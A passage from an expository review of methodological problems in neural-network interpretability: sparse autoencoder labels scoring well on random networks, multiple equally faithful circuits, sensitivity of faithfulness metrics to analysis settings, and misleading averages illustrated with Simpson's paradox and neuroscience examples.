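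To score a label, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues based each label on up to 15 of the passages that activated the latent most strongly, then tested it on 50 passages that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. Including weaker activations tests whether the label fits more than the strongest examples. Including random passages lowers the score of a label so vague that it fits everything.

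Random negatives are a weak test of labels that are only somewhat too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "trainers", its label is "sport and clothing", and 2% of ordinary passages fit that label. All 50 positive passages fit it, and so does about one of the 50 negative ones, so the label scores 99%. But if the latent fires on only one in 10,000 ordinary passages, about 200 of every 10,000 fit the label, and it is wrong for about 199 of them.

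A better test would include passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent, which is also how a researcher would detect absorption. For latent 6510, random negatives would rarely include the word "short", so the label "starts with S" could score well and researchers would miss that the latent doesn't activate on that word.

### Good labels from random networks

If good labels showed that a network had learned something, they should be rare for networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of three randomised versions:

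- the model's actual weights from before training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained vectors for tokens at the input and output

As a control, they also ran the trained model on random noise, drawing a new vector each time a token occurred, so the same token no longer had a consistent representation.

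Heap and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to label 100 random latents from each autoencoder, then tested the labels in two ways. In detection, the model used a label to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it used the label to predict whether the latent activates on the marked tokens in a passage. Both tests were scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one and is 0.5 for random guessing.

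In the largest model tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smaller models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found that label scores separated the two, so the overlap doesn't occur in every network.

A random network can produce such latents because it still gives each word roughly the same vector every time. If x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are non-zero, then multiplying x by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few directions. The sparse structure of language can therefore pass through untrained weights in a form that an autoencoder can find. The nonlinear parts of a random network may even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder might correctly describe this simple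 processing, but the label scores cannot support the claim that training produced the categories.

One latent in an untrained Pythia-6.9B received a label that began with nouns for "people who train others". The three passages that activated the latent most strongly were about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes, and all contained the word "trainers".

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many words each latent responds to. They calculated the entropy

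H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. H is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Randomised networks had well-labelled latents mainly when those latents responded to one or two tokens. Only the trained network also had latents that responded to many different words and still fitted their labels.

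### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

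The soft-frozen baseline came close to full training. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for full training, and with JumpReLU it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. It matched full training on an editing test, in which changing a few latents has to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

But this baseline is much less random than it sounds, because training can put a lot of information into each latent without breaking the rule. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, for any direction u perpendicular to r. Its cosine with u is 0.6, while a random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a cosine with u of about 0.02.

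The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on the editing test, compared with more than 0.7 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7. The exception was a test of how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where random and trained directions both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

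### Claims about trained networks that survive

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stability across seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than label scores do. They trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable latents collapsed, while it stayed large for the trained GPT-2 over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Labels for the random network's latents could still score highly. In the trained network, removing a sample of stable latents from the reconstruction harmed next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those fire less often.

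The content of the labels helped distinguish stable from unstable latents even where their scores did not. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

The claim that a trained GPT-2 contains structure that a random one lacks is well supported and doesn't depend on any particular seed. But a stable latent is not necessarily one of the network's own categories. Absorption comes from the objective, which is the same for every seed, so a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on the same S words could reappear in run after run. Finding a latent again with a different autoencoder design and dictionary size would be stronger evidence that the category is the network's own than finding it with a hundred more seeds.

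Claims about a single direction can also hold regardless of the dictionary if they rest on an intervention. Chanin and colleagues showed that Gemma uses a particular direction to name the first letter of "short", which is true whichever dictionary a researcher uses. Claims about the dictionary as a whole are harder to defend. Researchers choose the number of latents, so it doesn't estimate how many features the network has. Failing to find a latent for a concept is also poor evidence that the network lacks it, since another seed or a larger dictionary may well produce one.

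## Analysis settings and multiple valid explanations

Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn different latents. Similarly, two researchers can study the same behaviour of the same network with the same software and still report different circuits.

One possible reason is flexibility in the analysis. A circuit search needs settings, such as a way of disabling components and a cut-off for keeping them. Researchers usually report one combination, so readers can't see what the others would have given. In 2011 the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned that undisclosed choices of this kind let an analyst present almost anything as significant. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) mentions projects in which even well-intentioned experts reached largely different outcomes when they analysed the same dataset independently. The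 paper is about multiverse analysis, a possible remedy in which researchers run every combination of reasonable choices and interpret the results together.

Another possible reason is that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Fully disclosing the settings does not solve this problem. If everyone used the same settings, they would all report the same circuit, but only because those settings led to one of several equally good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this ambiguity also makes results more sensitive to settings, since different settings can lead a search to different explanations that all fit.

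### A network with a spare pathway

A problem is identifiable if only one permitted explanation fits best. Collecting more data does not change this. For example, someone who only ever sees the sum of two numbers cannot work out the numbers, however often they see it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a tiny network with the same problem. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A candidate circuit is any set of these nodes. To test a circuit, the researcher holds every node outside it at 0 and checks whether the output still matches the full network's.

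| Circuit | Errors on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nodes | wrong whenever X = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | none | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | none | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | none | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have perfect faithfulness. More data would not separate them, because X has only two values and all three circuits are right on both. A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B} and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which no criterion that treats the two nodes alike can break. Setting the nodes individually separates the three circuits. The output of {B} does not change when the researcher sets A to 1, and the output of {A} does not change when the researcher sets B to 1. Only {A, B}, which the preference for small circuits eliminated, matches the full network.

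The result also depends on the direction of the intervention. If a researcher runs the network on X = 1 and disables one node at a time, the output never changes, and she may conclude that neither node does anything. If she starts from X = 0 and switches one node at a time to 1, she finds both. In a network that needs A *and* B, disabling nodes one at a time would find both, and switching them on one at a time would find neither. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this asymmetry among the open problems of circuit discovery.

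### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They began by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Because an activation is a number, they had to choose which values count as 0 and which as 1, and there may be several ways to do this. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron can be read as an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.3, or as an AND gate if it is 0.7. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for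 a total of 45,543.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both formulas passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 different ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

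These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The search kept every perfect circuit regardless of size, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. But the two formulas have different intermediate steps, and the standard test could not determine which one the network uses. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks together, are less ambiguous than toy ones, but in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten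 zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

An exhaustive search of a whole language model is impossible, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran one on small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions needed two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference.

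Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more sure), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. Although the experiment found several ways to change an answer, it does not show that the model has several ways of producing the original one.

### Alignment maps without limits

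To run an interchange intervention, a researcher must first specify where in the activations the algorithm's variable is. She does this with an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. She assigns some entries in the list to the variable, replaces them with the values from another input, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. If the map is linear, these entries correspond to directions in activation space. A nonlinear map allows far more complex matches between the variable and the activations.

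Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output. The result probably holds because, if the activations identify the input, a flexible map can work out the algorithm's variable from them, whether or not the network computes that variable. The map can also match each combination of swapped values with activations that give the required output.

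Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes the network can do the task.

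Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training in the 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance throughout. A linear test can therefore separate a trained network from a random one, but it may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. But their results suggest that the complexity required is informative, since simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient as training went on.

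### Different ways to disable a component

IOI is also the task performed by the most studied circuit in any language model, which Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small. They measured the circuit's faithfulness by taking the gap between its scores for the right and wrong names as a percentage of the full model's gap, and got 87%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept this circuit fixed and varied how its faithfulness was measured. Wang and colleagues had disabled whole components outside the circuit by replacing their activations with averages. Disabling individual connections instead raised the faithfulness score substantially, and in the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did disabling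 components at every position in the text.

The circuit's score even depended on whether percentages were computed before or after averaging. Suppose the gap between the names is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and 3 and 2 on the same prompts in the circuit. The average gap is 2.5 in both, so the circuit scores 100%. But if the researcher first computes a percentage for each prompt, she gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a large increase of this kind for the IOI circuit. They also compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same methods.

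Some of these settings change the question as well as the score. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. For each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection doesn't belong in the circuit if the test replaces its value with the value from another input, because nothing changes, but it does belong if the test sets the value to zero, because that destroys the information. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms on this model and concluded that they made mistakes. The algorithms had used values from other inputs, but the researchers had compared the results with a circuit that assumed zeros. All three algorithms were perfect when compared with the circuit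 for values from other inputs.

Yavuz found the same effect in Qwen3-0.6B, a model that was trained rather than compiled. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations hardly varied from question to question. The model depends on these activations, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carry information about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm. A researcher who had only zeroed the neurons and compared them with random ones might have reported a circuit for recalling capitals.

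Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often the worse of two circuits of the same size scores higher on faithfulness. To decide which was worse, they replaced everything outside each circuit with values from other prompts and checked its answers on new prompts. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when faithfulness was measured with the same kind of replacement, and in 53.4% when it was measured with zeros. The second figure is less alarming because the two tests used different replacements and so measured different things. However, among circuits from four search algorithms, the worse one still scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs when both tests used the same kind of replacement. This may be partly because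 faithfulness compared the models' output probabilities, while the test on new prompts counted only their answers.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions.

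The analysis crossed seven settings:

- the objective of the search
- the replacement for disabled components
- the source of the altered prompts
- the evaluation metric
- the rule for circuit size
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running it. One search objective crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of options, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit satisfied the size rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program described each circuit's main location and size class in a statement such as "early layers, distributed".

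The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of specifications that produce statement c, and N is the total number of specifications. If six specifications out of ten produced one statement and four produced another, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%. Mahale's specifications produced nine different statements, so F can be at most about 89%.

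| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The metric affected the result more than any other setting, and the seed had little effect. The most common statement was produced by 41.1% of specifications. Mahale proposed filing a statement only if nearly all specifications produce it, and even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80%.

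The most common statement was "early layers, distributed". The next, with 28.5%, was "late layers, sparse", so the two most common statements place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the network. Circuit size explains much of what Mahale calls a contradiction. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed", since no other statement about large circuits is common enough. A small circuit in the late layers could lie inside a large circuit whose edges are mostly early, and both statements would then be true. Size can't explain everything, because 27.1% of pairs of circuits of the same size still differed on the layers. At each size below 5,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements.

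Size also affects the study's most striking figure, a median overlap of 4% between the edges of two circuits. A circuit of 10 edges entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 overlaps with it by only 0.1%, and these were the two most common sizes. Given the sizes Mahale reports, the median would be only 5% even if every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one. Pairs of equal-sized circuits provide better evidence of instability. They make up about a fifth of all pairs and could overlap completely, yet only 1% of all pairs have an overlap above 80%.

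### Are the circuits better than random ones?

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. Over all pairs, the flip rate was 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones, so the discovered circuits seem less consistent than chance. Among pairs of equal size, however, the flip rate was lower for discovered circuits (27.5%) than for random ones (42.3%). This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data reverses within each group.

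The reversal happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so all random circuits of that size yield the same statement. These circuits make up 45% of the random collection, and their agreement lowers the pooled flip rate without reflecting how the model works. At every size up to 200 edges, discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones. With 10 edges, for example, the flip rate was 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits were less consistent, but this comparison has little value because nearly all random circuits in that range yield the same statement.

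The circuits could still differ in structure and perform the same computation, as in phantom specialisation. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same prompts. The pairs agreed on 60.3% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. But the smallest circuits were only about 51% accurate, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, and a third of the circuits had just 10 edges. If two circuits both fail at the task, a disagreement between them isn't a conflict between valid explanations.

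The flip rate of 73.2% includes circuits that barely work and specifications that test different questions, such as those that use zeros and those that use values from other prompts, so it doesn't measure how ambiguous the evidence is. To measure that ambiguity, a researcher would have to hold the question constant, keep only the circuits that perform well on it, and count how many different ones remain.

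The findings also call for caution because the study is a preprint by a single author on one task in one small model. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. The size rule discarded only 13 of 3,960 specifications under one metric but 3,083 under another, so the first metric supplied 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. Mahale describes the flip rate as a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options, but adding options could also lower the rate if their results mostly matched the common statements.

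### Narrowing the candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for ambiguous results, depending on the cause. When the permitted explanations are too flexible, as with unrestricted alignment maps, researchers should restrict them. When a network has several pathways that are each sufficient, researchers should intervene in more ways.

It was obvious which interventions to add in the network with nodes A and B, but it usually isn't in a large network, because two pathways may back each other up on some inputs but not others. Until someone finds interventions that distinguish between the candidate explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them, for example by saying that either pathway is enough.

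Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A pragmatist might likewise accept any circuit that serves the purpose at hand, but equally faithful circuits may not serve it equally well. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1 and has a report that names only {A}. The report is perfectly faithful by the usual test, but if she disables A, the network will still output 1 through B.

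## Averages over unlike cases

Pooling circuits of different sizes reversed the result of the comparison with random circuits in Mahale's multiverse of circuit searches. Averages over heads, neurons or prompts can mislead in the same way.

Anyone who reads an average as a description of the cases behind it assumes that those cases behave alike. This homogeneity assumption takes three common forms in interpretability. Researchers who report one circuit for a task assume that the model handles every prompt in the test set the same way. Those who report an average for "grammar heads" assume that heads with this label resemble one another. Those who count a thousand neurons as a thousand observations assume that neurons from one network are no more alike than neurons from different networks.

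### Simpson's paradox

Suppose a researcher sorts 200 attention heads into types A and B, disables each head in turn and records how far the model's score drops. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Late heads | Early heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.50 (90 heads) | 0.10 (10 heads) | 0.46 |
| Type B | 0.60 (10 heads) | 0.20 (90 heads) | 0.24 |

She reports that, overall, type A heads matter almost twice as much as type B heads. But type B heads matter more by 0.10 among both the early heads and the late heads, so this is a case of Simpson's paradox.

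Late heads of either type matter more than early ones by 0.40, and 90% of type A heads are late, compared with 10% of type B heads. Depth therefore contributes 0.40 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.32 in favour of type A. At the same depth, type B heads matter more by 0.10, which reduces the gap to the 0.22 she reported. If half the heads of each type were late, the averages would be 0.30 for type A and 0.40 for type B.

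Both comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. An engineer who is about to disable a random head of one type or the other can use the pooled averages to predict which will do more damage. To test whether type A's function makes a head important, she should compare heads at the same depth. The architecture fixes a head's depth before training starts, so depth cannot be a result of the head's type. The size of a head's output could be a result of its type, so comparing only heads with equal-sized outputs might remove part of the effect she wants to measure. Even at the same depth, she can't be sure that no other property matters, because splitting the late heads by another property could reverse the order again.

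### A thousand neurons from five networks

Suppose another researcher measures 200 neurons in each of five networks that started from different random weights. She wants to know whether a certain score is above zero on average in networks of this kind. She has 1,000 measurements, but the neurons in one network share a training history, so their scores may be somewhat alike. The intra-class correlation ρ measures this likeness as the share of the total variance that lies between networks. With m neurons per network, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent neurons by a factor known as the design effect:

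1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even a correlation of 0.05 matters with 200 neurons per network, because the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. Her 1,000 neurons carry as much information as 1,000/10.95, or about 91, independent ones. If she ignores this, her standard error will be too small by a factor of 3.3, and a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate will have a rate of about 55%.

Measuring more neurons in the same networks hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 5/0.05 = 100 independent neurons. Spreading her 1,000 measurements over ten networks would raise it to 168.

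The size of the problem depends on the claim. For a claim about one particular network, differences between networks don't matter. If a researcher compares two types of neuron that both occur in every network, anything that raises all of a network's scores equally cancels out. The size of the problem then depends on how much the difference between the types varies from network to network. Parts within a network can also form clusters, as the heads in a layer could in the invented study of grammar heads.

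### Smooth averages of sudden changes

An average can also have a shape that none of the individual cases has. Suppose ten mice are tested in ten sessions, and before each session a different mouse learns the task overnight, going from 50% to 100% correct. The group average rises in a straight line by 5 percentage points per session, although no mouse ever scores between 50% and 100%. The slope reflects how far apart in time the mice learn, not how fast any mouse learns.

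Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace discussion of this problem to the psychologists Krechevsky in the 1930s and William Estes in the 1950s. They argue that neuroscientists still describe reward learning as slow partly because of averaging over animals. Averaging all of one animal's trials in a session likewise hides any jump during the session. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn lists by repetition, notes that almost every experiment shows gradual improvement in pooled data, which does not establish that individuals improve gradually.

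Averaging can also distort the shape of gradual curves. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* shows error rates for five people of different ability. All five curves rise equally steeply as problems get harder, but their average looks like none of them. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends an earlier result that averages of exponential curves tend towards a power function. For example, suppose each learner's error falls as e^(−rt), where t is time and the rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average error is then 1/(1 + t). At t = 9 it is still 10%, while a learner with the average rate has an error of about 0.01%. A curve fitted to the average might suggest that learning slows, although each learner's error shrinks at a constant proportional rate.

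A language model's training loss is an average over a huge number of next-token predictions, so it could fall smoothly even if the model learned each kind of prediction suddenly. Telling whether the learning was sudden or gradual requires separate loss curves for individual predictions or for groups of similar ones.

Averages can also hide how mechanisms change during training. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how much these circuits reuse the same components. In OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, average reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of training and declined afterwards. This decline could mean that the circuits for all the prompts drifted apart slowly, or that the circuits for different groups of prompts switched abruptly to other components at different times.

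Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest aligning the animals' curves at the point where each reaches a set level of performance before averaging them. This preserves a sudden change that occurs at different times in different animals, but it can also make one appear where there was none. With noisy data, the first score above the threshold is likely to be inflated by chance, so the aligned average will jump at that point even if every animal improves gradually. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the trials to find the crossing point and plotting the other half.

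A gradual curve may have causes other than averaging. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe experiments in which mice learned to lick for water after one tone and not after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials with no water available than on ordinary trials. Performance on ordinary trials therefore understated what the mice had learned, and aligning the curves would not have corrected this.

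### Maps that describe nobody

Averaging can also produce geometric structure that no individual case has. Psychologists use multidimensional scaling to map items so that those people judge more similar are closer together. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* warns that a standard scaling model often fits averaged judgements very well even when it fits no individual's judgements. For example, if half the participants judge objects only by size and the other half only by colour, averaging their judgements produces a two-dimensional map that no participant uses.

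Averaging a concept's activations over many prompts before plotting them carries a similar risk. In the weekday experiments, such averages were a fair description because different contexts moved all seven clusters together. If some contexts had moved Monday towards Sunday and others had moved it towards Friday, the average could have shown a tidy ring that appeared in no single context.

### Steps and ramps

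Mark Humphries's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, recounts a long dispute over whether a famous average describes the neurons behind it. Monkeys watched moving dots and reported whether most of them were going left or right. Averaged over trials and neurons, activity in part of the cortex ramped up in proportion to the evidence for one answer, and an influential theory holds that these neurons accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold. But most of the individual neurons did not ramp. Latimer and colleagues then reported that, on single trials, even neurons whose activity increased seemed to step up suddenly instead of climbing gradually.

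Critics questioned whether anyone could tell a step from a ramp on a single trial, and a calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trial. The average over trials is then a perfect ramp, which halfway through reaches 30 spikes per second, or 1.5 spikes in a 50-millisecond window. If every trial were a ramp and the spikes came at random, the variance of the count would also be 1.5. With steps, half the trials would have an expected count of 0.5 and the other half 2.5, which raises the variance to 2.5. The variance therefore contains information that is lost in the average. But ramps that are steeper on some trials than on others would also raise the variance, so researchers have to choose between detailed models using only a few spikes per trial. According to Humphries, some neurons look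 more like steppers and others more like rampers, and the question is not settled.

He also considers the reply that the rest of the brain may respond only to the combined signal of many neurons, in which case single neurons would matter less. Nobody knows whether this is so. Artificial networks are easier to understand in this respect because a later layer receives weighted sums over many neurons, so an average over neurons may be close to a quantity the network uses. But a model processing one prompt never receives an average over other prompts, so that kind of average exists only in the researcher's analysis.

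### One circuit for two mechanisms

Most automated circuit searches take an average over prompts. They estimate how much each edge e contributes to the answer on each prompt, average these scores,

s(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e; xᵢ)

and build the circuit from the edges with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure returns a single circuit however many mechanisms the prompts involve.

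To show this, they deliberately mixed addition ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits containing 5% of its edges. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component disabled.

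| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily have described it as one mechanism.

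Rai and colleagues then asked whether prompts for a single task can differ this much. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI prompts with three people instead of two, found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the noise in the test prompts.

| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
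|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The overall rate of two-way transfer, 32%, averages over tasks whose rates range from 14% for IOI to 100% for sequence completion. Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding. The pairs also overlap heavily. Eight of the entity-binding variants differ only in the position of the object in question, and their eight circuits can form 28 pairs.

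Since one-way transfer is ambiguous, the seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The noise estimate also omits variation from repeating the circuit search, which was large in the study of rare and common words. Some differences are probably too big for this variation to explain. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

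### Prompt families

Researchers can avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) does this for IOI. Whenever an attention head attends to a token, the method looks for a small set of signals that caused it. Each signal is one earlier component's contribution along one direction. Removing the selected signals must bring the attention weight below a threshold.

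They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The recipient comes first in one order, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the giver comes first in the other. They traced the circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared.

The circuits fell into clusters that Franco and colleagues call prompt families. In GPT-2 small, each order of the names had its own family. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the families corresponded to the prompts' wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, the families did not divide cleanly by either. A researcher who split the prompts by name order in all three models would therefore have chosen the right groups only for GPT-2 small.

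The same component can also respond to different signals in each family. One late attention head in GPT-2 small helps to copy the recipient's name in both. When the recipient comes second, the head responds to a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, that signal is unavailable, and the head relies on more general signs of repeated structure. The combined input signals in the two families point in partly opposite directions. A list of components based on averages over all the prompts would include this head, but averaging its input signals would partly cancel out the differences between them.

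A clustering algorithm can produce groups from almost anything, so the evidence for these prompt families is that the algorithm recovered the templates without access to them. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with different structures for different frequency bands, so only a transfer test between prompt families could show that the families use different mechanisms.

Whether the prompts look alike also depends on the choice of unit. Franco and colleagues found weaker clusters when they compared only components or edges and ignored the signals. For each prompt, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of units that contributed most as its circuit. They then calculated the share of each circuit made up of units that appeared for at least half of the prompts in the task. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they were individual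 MLP neurons.

Much of the agreement in the first figure is not specific to the task, so it is weak evidence that one circuit describes the whole task. Circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs, and disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. The shared neurons were few but more specific, since disabling them harmed performance on their own task far more than on others. The prompts therefore use similar large components but mostly different neurons within them.

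### Failures behind a good average

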